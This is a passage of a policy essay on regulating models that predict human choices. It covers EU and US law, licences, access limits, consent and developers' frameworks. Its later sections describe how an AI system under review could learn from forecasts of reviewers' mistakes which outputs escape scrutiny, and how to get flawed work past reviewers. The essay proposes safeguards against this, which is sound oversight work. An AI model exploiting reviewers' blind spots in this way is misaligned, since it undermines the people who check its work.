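Predictions can also count as sensitive data. The court ruled in 2022 that information is sensitive if it indirectly reveals something like a person's sexual orientation. Someone who used Chiron to estimate whether an identified person has depression would probably be processing health data, which requires explicit consent or another narrow exception. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) argues more generally that rules for collected data are no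 longer enough, because AI systems also infer information and act on it.

The GDPR does much less to stop programs from exploiting weaknesses that everyone shares than weaknesses specific to one person, because a program like the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained can exploit shared weaknesses without knowing who the person is.

The GDPR may soon change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a November 2025 package in which the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to cut companies' costs. Parliament was still working on the data protection part of the package in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

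### Political targeting

Since October 2025, EU law has let campaigns use personal data to target political adverts online only if they collected the data directly from the voter and the voter explicitly agreed to this use. Agreeing to a website's general terms is not enough. Even with consent, campaigns may not profile voters using sensitive data, such as their political opinions, religion or health. Each advert must carry a label and a notice that shows who paid for it and whether the advert was targeted. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU rather than comply.

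These rules restrict the use of personal data to tailor messages, which added little to persuasion in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A chatbot that gives every voter the same long list of facts and half-truths could be almost as persuasive without breaking them. The rules probably matter more for choosing who sees an advert, where personal data may be more useful. They also protect voters' privacy, which is worth doing whether or not targeting works.

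It is less clear how the rules apply to a conversation. If a voter tells a campaign's chatbot that she can't afford higher taxes and the chatbot changes its argument in response, it has used personal data to tailor a political message. But the rules concern techniques for choosing who receives an advert, and the chatbot was already talking to her when it tailored the message.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

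On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add rules on manipulative design. Parliament and the EU's member states have not yet taken positions, so the proposal is not binding.

*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) goes through the proposed EU law article by article. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing a website or app in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Existing law has a similar ban, but only for online platforms. Unlike the AI Act, Article 10 doesn't mention significant harm. In cases that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

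The rules on personalisation are weaker. Article 12 would ban adverts based on profiling if they use sensitive data or if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with the same certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect more data to find out.

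This is a poor fit for choice models, which can exploit a vulnerability without identifying it. Suppose an airline's model learns that people who search for flights at night, from a phone, for travel the next morning will pay almost any fare. Suppose also that many of them are going to see a dying relative. The model only learned a pattern in sales records, so the airline could say it did not know anyone was vulnerable.

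The explanatory memorandum of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) refers to a mandate to tackle online profiling, especially where companies exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit such vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 contains no such ban.

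Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new bans on manipulative design but objects that the package leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well from personalised prices and AI agents.

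### Personalised prices and deceptive design in the United States

American lawmakers have concentrated on "surveillance pricing". Schwartz (2026), in *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, describes it as corporations offering two people the same product at different prices, based on data about them.

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which took effect in 2025, requires most sellers who set prices with an algorithm that uses customers' personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Sellers don't have to reveal which data they used or what anyone else paid, so customers can't tell from the notice whether they got a good price. In June 2026 the state's legislature voted to ban such pricing (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). The governor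 had not signed the bill by mid-November.

*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists four other places that have already passed bans: New Jersey, Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. New Jersey's law, signed in July, covers groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). On 12 November New York's City Council approved a broader ban by 44 votes to 5. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that it covers prices online and in shops, and that the city will be able to fine companies up to $1,000 for each illegal transaction once the ban takes effect.

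Public evidence that companies do this is limited, and many companies deny it. The council cited a whistleblower who said that a ride-hailing app charged people more if their phone battery was low, because they might have no other way home. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. It had not banned the practice.

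A ban also has to deal with discounts. Suppose one customer would pay at most $60 for a pair of shoes and another would pay at most $100. A shop that can charge them different prices earns $160. If the law forbids this, the shop can set the price at $100 for everyone and send the first customer a personal $40 voucher. Both then pay the same as before. According to Smalley, New York City exempts "bona fide discounts" that are legitimate and transparent, such as loyalty programmes and student discounts. How well the ban works will depend on whether the city treats such a voucher as a bona fide discount.

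#### Deceptive design

The main federal rule on manipulation in general is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so this test is easier to apply to the rail company than the AI Act's threshold is. The false deadline would be illegal even if it weren't unfair, because it is clearly deceptive.

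The FTC has used its powers against manipulative websites. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC accusations that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. The case was about the design of web pages that millions of people saw, and the FTC did not need to show that Amazon had predicted anything about individual users.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, prohibits companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. Companies that use automated decisions for marketing must also offer either an option that is not based on the customer's personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

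### Three cases

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to three uses of an individual prediction.

| Case | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A shop predicts the highest price one customer will accept | Legal if it has a legal basis for profiling and discloses that the price is personalised | Banned for some or all goods in a few places; New York State requires disclosure; few limits elsewhere |
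| A campaign picks a message for each voter | Needs explicit consent for online adverts; profiling with sensitive data is banned | Mostly untouched |
| An employer predicts which reviewer will miss a flaw | Legal if it has a legal basis and informs staff; more duties from December 2027 | Mostly untouched; California has a new law |

#### The shop

The AI Act's bans on manipulation usually don't apply to a shop that personalises its prices, because the customer sees the real price and can refuse it, so she is not deceived. However, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires online shops to tell customers if an automated decision personalised the price. Article 22 of the GDPR might also apply if a price is so high that it effectively excludes someone from an important product.

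The American bans restrict how predictions are used but not the predictions themselves. A shop in New York City will still be allowed to estimate what each customer would pay, as long as it doesn't use the estimate to set their price. It could use the same estimate to show expensive products first to customers it expects to spend more. Stopping that would require limits on the data or on the prediction. California's legislature tried to limit the data by banning the sale of sensitive information, but the governor vetoed the ban as "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

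#### The campaign

In the EU, a political campaign can't legally buy a database, use it to estimate each voter's fears and send online adverts to match. It could use data that voters gave it directly for this purpose, but probably few would agree. Even consent may not be enough if the campaign predicts how someone will vote, because the prediction reveals a political opinion.

The AI Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence how people vote and voters see their output directly. From December 2027, these systems must meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. A campaign that uses AI only to plan its leaflet routes is exempt.

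In the United States, the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, and consumer protection law covers commerce but not political campaigns. A company could therefore be fined for misleading someone about a product, but not for choosing the most frightening true message about a candidate. Some states regulate AI-generated images of candidates, but these laws don't cover how campaigns choose which voters to target.

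#### The employer

European law regulates an employer's protective use of these models more heavily than a shop's use of them to set prices. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting performance at work, so the employer needs a legal basis. Consent is usually a weak one because employees may feel unable to refuse. The AI Act does not list shops' pricing systems as high-risk, but it does list systems that monitor and evaluate workers. From December 2027, an employer will have to tell staff before using such a system on them.

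The difference makes sense because a reviewer can't easily leave her job. But the rules may discourage tools that would help her. The Act itself requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A model that predicts when overseers will do this could be one of the better ways to keep them aware of it.

The employer can avoid some of the burden by not profiling individuals. The Act exempts certain systems that only detect patterns in past human decisions, or deviations from them, if they don't replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people. A program that learns which kinds of flaws the whole team tends to miss, and sends code likely to contain them to a second reviewer, may qualify, while one that scores each reviewer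 would not. This is one of the few places where the law treats predictions about individuals differently from predictions about populations.

Whether a prediction is legal also depends on the data it uses. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may use a reviewer's past reviews to predict her next mistake, but may not read her frustration from her face or voice to do so, even if the prediction is accurate or well-meant.

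In the United States, few rules stop an employer from making either prediction. The main exception is California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), it prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems for discipline and dismissal decisions, and restricts other activities, including behavioural analyses. Sending a risky code change to a second reviewer is neither discipline nor dismissal, but before scoring its staff, a Californian employer would want to establish whether the forecast behind that decision counts as a behavioural analysis.

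## Who may build, release and use these models

Most of these laws apply once someone collects data about a person or acts on a prediction. Another approach is to control who has the model. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues argue in *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) that an accurate model of someone's vulnerabilities may be more dangerous than an inaccurate one if its owner has a reason to manipulate that person. Marcel Binz, who led the work on Centaur, also thinks it matters who does the research. He says in the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* (2025) that a public institute is free to study questions that industry often neglects.

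Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to build one program that exploited people in the trust game and another that treated them fairly. This supports the idea that how a model is used depends on its owner's goals. If so, it might be enough to keep choice models away from sellers and give them to safety researchers.

But the model is usually the easiest part to get. To steer Maria, the rail company needs records of how its customers choose, a way to reach them, and experiments that show which messages work. It already has the records and a way to reach customers, and it can run the experiments whenever it likes. Training Centaur took about five days on one graphics processor, so removing it from the internet would hardly slow the company down. Someone who has Centaur but no customers can do much less. Controlling the records and the means of reaching customers therefore matters more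 than controlling any published model.

Restrictions can still be worthwhile if they hinder manipulation more than they hinder work on oversight. Many of them do the opposite.

### The release terms of Centaur and Chiron

Centaur and its training data are available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as heise online's *AI model "Centaur" predicts human behavior* reports. The data, *Psych-101*, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. Only the test set is restricted. Users must share their contact information and accept conditions before they can open it, and its description includes a request not to redistribute it. These restrictions are probably meant to protect the test rather than the public, because a model trained on the test set would get an undeservedly high score.

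Binz and colleagues also trained a smaller version, Minitaur, which runs on the free graphics processors in Google's Colab service. It is less reliable than Centaur on unfamiliar experiments, but anyone with a web browser can try it.

Centaur builds on a Llama model, which Meta releases under its own terms. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits intentionally deceiving people, and inferring health or other sensitive information about them without legally required consent. It has no separate rule against manipulation. A seller who sends a true message when a customer is too tired to think clearly might therefore comply, as long as the message is legal.

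Ye and colleagues state stricter limits on the use of Chiron, which they say is for scientific research only. They rule out unauthorised profiling, covert surveillance, and high-stakes automated decisions in hiring, credit, insurance and clinical diagnosis. The first page of their paper links to the code, the data and the weights (the numbers the network learned in training).

### Can anyone enforce the terms?

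Suppose an insurer downloads Chiron and uses it to estimate from applicants' emails which of them are depressed. To stop this by enforcing their terms, Ye and colleagues would have to discover the use, even though the model runs on the insurer's own computers. They would also have to show that the terms bound the insurer and that no licence already permitted the use.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is hard to restrict how people use open models. Developers usually can't monitor what people do with them. American courts are sceptical of terms that a user could reach through a link but never accepted. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 grants rights so broad that they conflict with a separate list of forbidden uses. Copyright requires a human author and may not cover weights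 at all, so the legal basis of the licence is also uncertain.

Chae and colleagues also examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use, while 61.4% had a permissive open-source licence. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) covers 1.7 million model repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. It reports that 12.1% of models had "responsible AI" licences, which restrict how a model may be used.

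Meta's policy has a stronger legal basis because it is part of the Llama licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Meta would still have to discover the breach.

Terms of use affect people who want to obey them. A bank's lawyers will probably stop it from using a model marked "research only" to hire staff. But they may also stop it from using the model to find code changes that its reviewers are likely to get wrong, while a fraudster ignores the terms. Strict enforcement could make this worse. For example, it could hinder research on manipulation, because building a manipulative program to test a defence looks a lot like misuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) discusses the difficulties and possible downsides of strict enforcement.

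### Vetting, limits and logs

Developers can keep more control by choosing who gets the model. Be.FM, another family of models of human behaviour built on Llama, is available only to people who fill in a request form. This vetting can exclude an anonymous fraudster, while a university researcher only has to wait for an answer. But once an approved user has a copy, the developer can't see what happens to it.

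Alternatively, the developer can keep the model on its own computers and let people send it questions. It can then limit the number of questions and log them. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, millionways lets customers either use its model Thorsten-4 over the internet under a written agreement or host it themselves. Hosting it themselves presumably gives the company much less insight into how they use it.

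Query limits stop some kinds of manipulation much better than others. Suppose a developer allows each customer 100,000 predictions a month.

| What the customer wants to do | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| Score 20 messages for each of a million people | 20,000,000 |
| Score 300 messages on 200 sample people, to find one message for everyone | 60,000 |
| Score 10,000 messages for one person | 10,000 |
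| Predict how 50 reviewers would each judge 1,000 outputs | 50,000 |

The first project would take more than 16 years, but the other three fit within a month. The limit therefore blocks personalisation for a million people, which added little to persuasion in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. It still allows a search for one good message, which worked much better, and an attack on a single engineer whose approval the attacker needs. A lower limit would stop the study of reviewers before it stopped the attack on the engineer.

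Logs can make up for some of this, because 10,000 messages aimed at one person look very different from 1,000 outputs judged by 50 reviewers. But someone has to read the logs, and the logs are sensitive because they record who wanted to know what about whom.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, recommends that developers protect models from unauthorised access and monitor them for misuse, and that hosting platforms adopt terms of service that reduce misuse. But it addresses threats to public safety, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and does not cover smaller specialised models like the networks that Dezfouli and colleagues used to steer people, which had at most ten units each.

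The draft counts only the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it, and this idea is useful for choice models too. Chiron's estimates of people's traits account for about 15% of the variation between people, compared with 10% to 12% for the general models that Ye and colleagues tested. If Chiron were withdrawn, a manipulator could still use the general models and would lose only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

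Offering a model only through a service that returns answers can do more harm to oversight. Lang and Forré suggest a method for correcting mistaken ratings that uses the model's internal activity, which such a service doesn't reveal. An employer would also have to send its reviewers' records, and perhaps its unpublished code, to another company. Binz favours open models that people run on their own computers because users then keep full control of their data.

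### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

Skladany's proposed ban on training data would act earlier. Choice models can learn human weaknesses without the banned research, but the proposal is still worth examining because Skladany has considered how to enforce it.

AI laboratories would have to document how they had excluded the forbidden material and disclose a random sample of their training data. Governments could use deceptive prompts to try to draw out any knowledge of that material from the models, and pay outside hackers who succeed. Skladany thinks foreign laboratories would probably comply with an American ban to keep their access to American customers. He also cites China's internet censorship as proof that removing whole topics from a large body of text is possible.

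Random samples would work quite well against a laboratory that ignored the ban. Suppose one document in 10,000 is about behavioural economics. A sample of 10,000 documents would contain none of them 37% of the time, but a sample of 50,000 would miss them all less than 1% of the time. Deciding which documents count as behavioural economics is harder. A sales manual may describe loss aversion without using the term, and a novel may show a con artist at work.

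It is also doubtful that the banned research is what makes models manipulative, since a list of psychological techniques made no clear difference in the trial by Sabour and colleagues. (Their assistants had probably learned plenty of psychology in training, so the trial doesn't show how a model without this knowledge would behave.)

The ban could seriously damage oversight, depending on how lawmakers word it. If "behavioral economics research" includes the data from experiments, the ban would cover most of Centaur's training data and much of Chiron's. Universities would lose their main way to build choice models, while a shopping platform could keep training on its own sales records. Skladany proposes exceptions for medical and educational tools but doesn't mention one for oversight. The educational exception wouldn't work for a tool that predicts reviewers' mistakes, because he would cut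 educational tools off from the internet and other AI programs, and this tool has to work alongside the AI system under review.

A narrower ban would make more sense. A laboratory could withhold only its reviewers' names and descriptions of its own checks, which would not hinder research on human error in general.

### Consent to a digital twin

Someone who agrees to an interview may not have agreed to let others build a model of them from it. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of Diego, a patient whose clinic builds a model of him, called a twin, from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. The clinic uses the twin to test whether a blunt message would motivate or shame him. An insurer could later use it to predict whether he will follow his treatment, which Diego never agreed to.

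One proposal would require separate permissions for collecting a person's data, building a model of them, simulating them, intervening on the basis of the results, letting the model act in their name, sharing it and using it for a new purpose. It would also give people the right to know that someone is simulating them and to dispute the model's output about them.

The people in existing datasets had much less say. Binz and colleagues used public data from 160 experiments and relied on the ethics approval each study had obtained as required. A participant who played a slot-machine game years ago could hardly have expected to help train a general model of human choice. This does little harm as long as the records contain only moves in a game, but the researchers would like to add people's age, personality and socioeconomic status. Those details would help the model distinguish between individuals,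 which both manipulators and overseers want.

Chiron's data is more personal. It includes student essays paired with the writers' depression scores, and tweets labelled with the author's mental-health condition. It also includes myPersonality, a collection of Facebook posts and personality scores that its owners stopped sharing with other researchers in 2018. Commercial data can be sensitive too. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that the youngest person interviewed for the research behind Thorsten-4 was eight.

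How fully people can withdraw from a model depends on how the developer built it. If a twin is a language model with an interview in its prompt, deleting the interview removes the twin. If the developer trained the model on the interview, the person's influence is spread across the weights, and the reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without the interview. Retraining a model like Centaur would take days, which is practical once a year but not after every request. Neither method changes copies that other people have already downloaded.

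*Who are you?* (2026) proposes that people be able to have unauthorised clones of themselves removed through a procedure like the one websites already use for copyright takedowns. This could work for a clone on a public website, but not for a copy on someone's laptop. The paper describes a commercial product, released in August, that uses a local copy of an archive of conversations, where no platform can enforce consent. Such archives also contain other people's secrets, such as a relative's address or a friend's sexual history, without those people's consent.

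Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person built without that person's knowledge or meaningful consent, and note that manipulation is one of the main reasons to build one. A consent rule can stop a reputable company from building or selling shadow twins, but it does little against criminals and has no effect on a program that exploits a weakness everyone shares.

Requiring consent hinders oversight research less than most other measures do. A laboratory with 200 reviewers can ask each of them, whereas a company that wants to model a million strangers can't easily do so. The main drawback is that reviewers who refuse may make different mistakes from those who agree.

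### What the large developers promise

The leading AI laboratories have very different policies on manipulation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes what the company does when a model becomes dangerously capable. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Before releasing a model that reaches this threshold, the company has to review whether its safeguards are adequate.

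OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The April 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm (thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. It now addresses persuasion through rules for its models and users. Its October 2025 usage policies prohibit political campaigning, manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities.

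Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions. The company addresses manipulation mainly through the character of its model, Claude. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it instructs Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and never with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. This could prevent Claude from manipulating a user by itself, but it could not stop a company from asking Claude for an innocent-looking prediction and acting on the answer.

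The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes the difference between the laboratories less important. It lists harmful manipulation, including through personalised targeting, as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models have to assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation under the code, although it had removed that risk from its own framework three months before the code was published.

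These commitments barely touch specialised choice models. As Chae and colleagues note, the EU's rules for frontier models mainly apply above $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations of training. A common estimate of the training effort is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. The Llama model behind Centaur has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives $6.3 \times 10^{24}$. That is below the threshold, and five more days on one processor add practically nothing. Chiron's base model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it is almost certainly far below.

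The laboratories' rules have more effect on people who use general models to predict behaviour, because the laboratories can refuse requests or close accounts. Refusals can also hinder research, although the effect seems small so far. When Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with general models, GPT-6 Sol refused 60 of their requests in a test with 4,767 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 98 requests in a simulation with 4,277 participants.

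### Modelling one's own reviewers

An employer or laboratory that predicts its reviewers' mistakes needs its own safeguards, because the predictions describe how to get bad work past those reviewers. Bonagiri and colleagues think the capacity to intervene on people should trigger stricter rules, regardless of a model's accuracy. That fits this case well, since even a weak forecast can help someone who can try many times.

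One proposal is to enforce limits on a model's purpose with labels on the data, access controls and logs. A model that predicts reviewers' choices, for example, could be used only to choose which outputs get a second review and to improve the tools. Without such a limit, managers will be tempted to use the same records to decide pay and promotion. Bonagiri and colleagues mention employers who might simulate whether a worker will burn out, resign or join a union.

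The employer should also keep the AI system under review from reading the forecasts, and the laboratory should not train on them. If the system learns which of its outputs went to a second reviewer, it can gradually work out which kinds of output the forecasts select. The employer should keep that information from the system too, and choose some outputs for second review at random. If the employer chooses 80 outputs by forecast and 20 at random from the other 850 approved outputs, the random reviews would catch only about 2% of the missed flaws in those 850, but over many batches they would show whether the forecasts still work.

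It would help even more if the program gave only one forecast for each submitted output and refused all other requests. The employer needs just one forecast for each output already in the queue, while someone trying to get bad code past a reviewer needs forecasts for many drafts to pick the best one. The rule would therefore make the program much less useful for an attack without making it less useful for oversight. Few other measures separate the two uses so clearly, and this one works only because the employer controls the queue.

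The team that trains an AI system benefits when reviewers approve its work, so people outside that team should hold any model that predicts individual reviewers' choices. In a large laboratory, a separate safety group could hold the model, and an independent body could review new uses. A company with ten engineers will find this separation difficult and may do better with a model of the average reviewer, which reveals less about any one person.

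Reviewers should be able to see and dispute what the model predicts about them. The employer should also delete old versions of the model, because people improve with practice and a profile from their first weeks soon becomes useless and unfair.

None of this prevents research on attacks. A laboratory that wants to know whether its AI system could exploit reviewers may have to build a program that tries to. It can test the program on volunteers who review work with planted flaws, and keep the results away from both the AI system and the real review queue.

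### The measures compared

| Measure | How far it hinders manipulation | What it costs oversight research |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use on open models | Little; careful companies obey, others can ignore them unnoticed | Little for universities; may deter employers with good intentions |
| Vetted access | Somewhat, against outsiders who can't build their own model | Some delay |
| Hosted access with query limits and logs | Well against profiling millions; poorly against one target or one message for everyone | High if researchers need the model's internal activity or can't share their data |
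| Ban on research about human weaknesses in training data | Little; models can learn the weaknesses from records of choices | Potentially very high |
| Separate consent for each use of a twin, with a right to withdraw | Moderately, against companies that follow the law; not at all where a weakness is shared | Low; reviewers are few and easy to ask |
| Developers' thresholds and usage policies | Moderately for general models on the developer's own service; hardly at all for small open ones | Low so far; occasional refusals |
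| Purpose limits, separation and one forecast per submitted output | Well against misuse of an employer's own model of its reviewers; irrelevant to customers and voters | Low for large organisations, higher for small ones |
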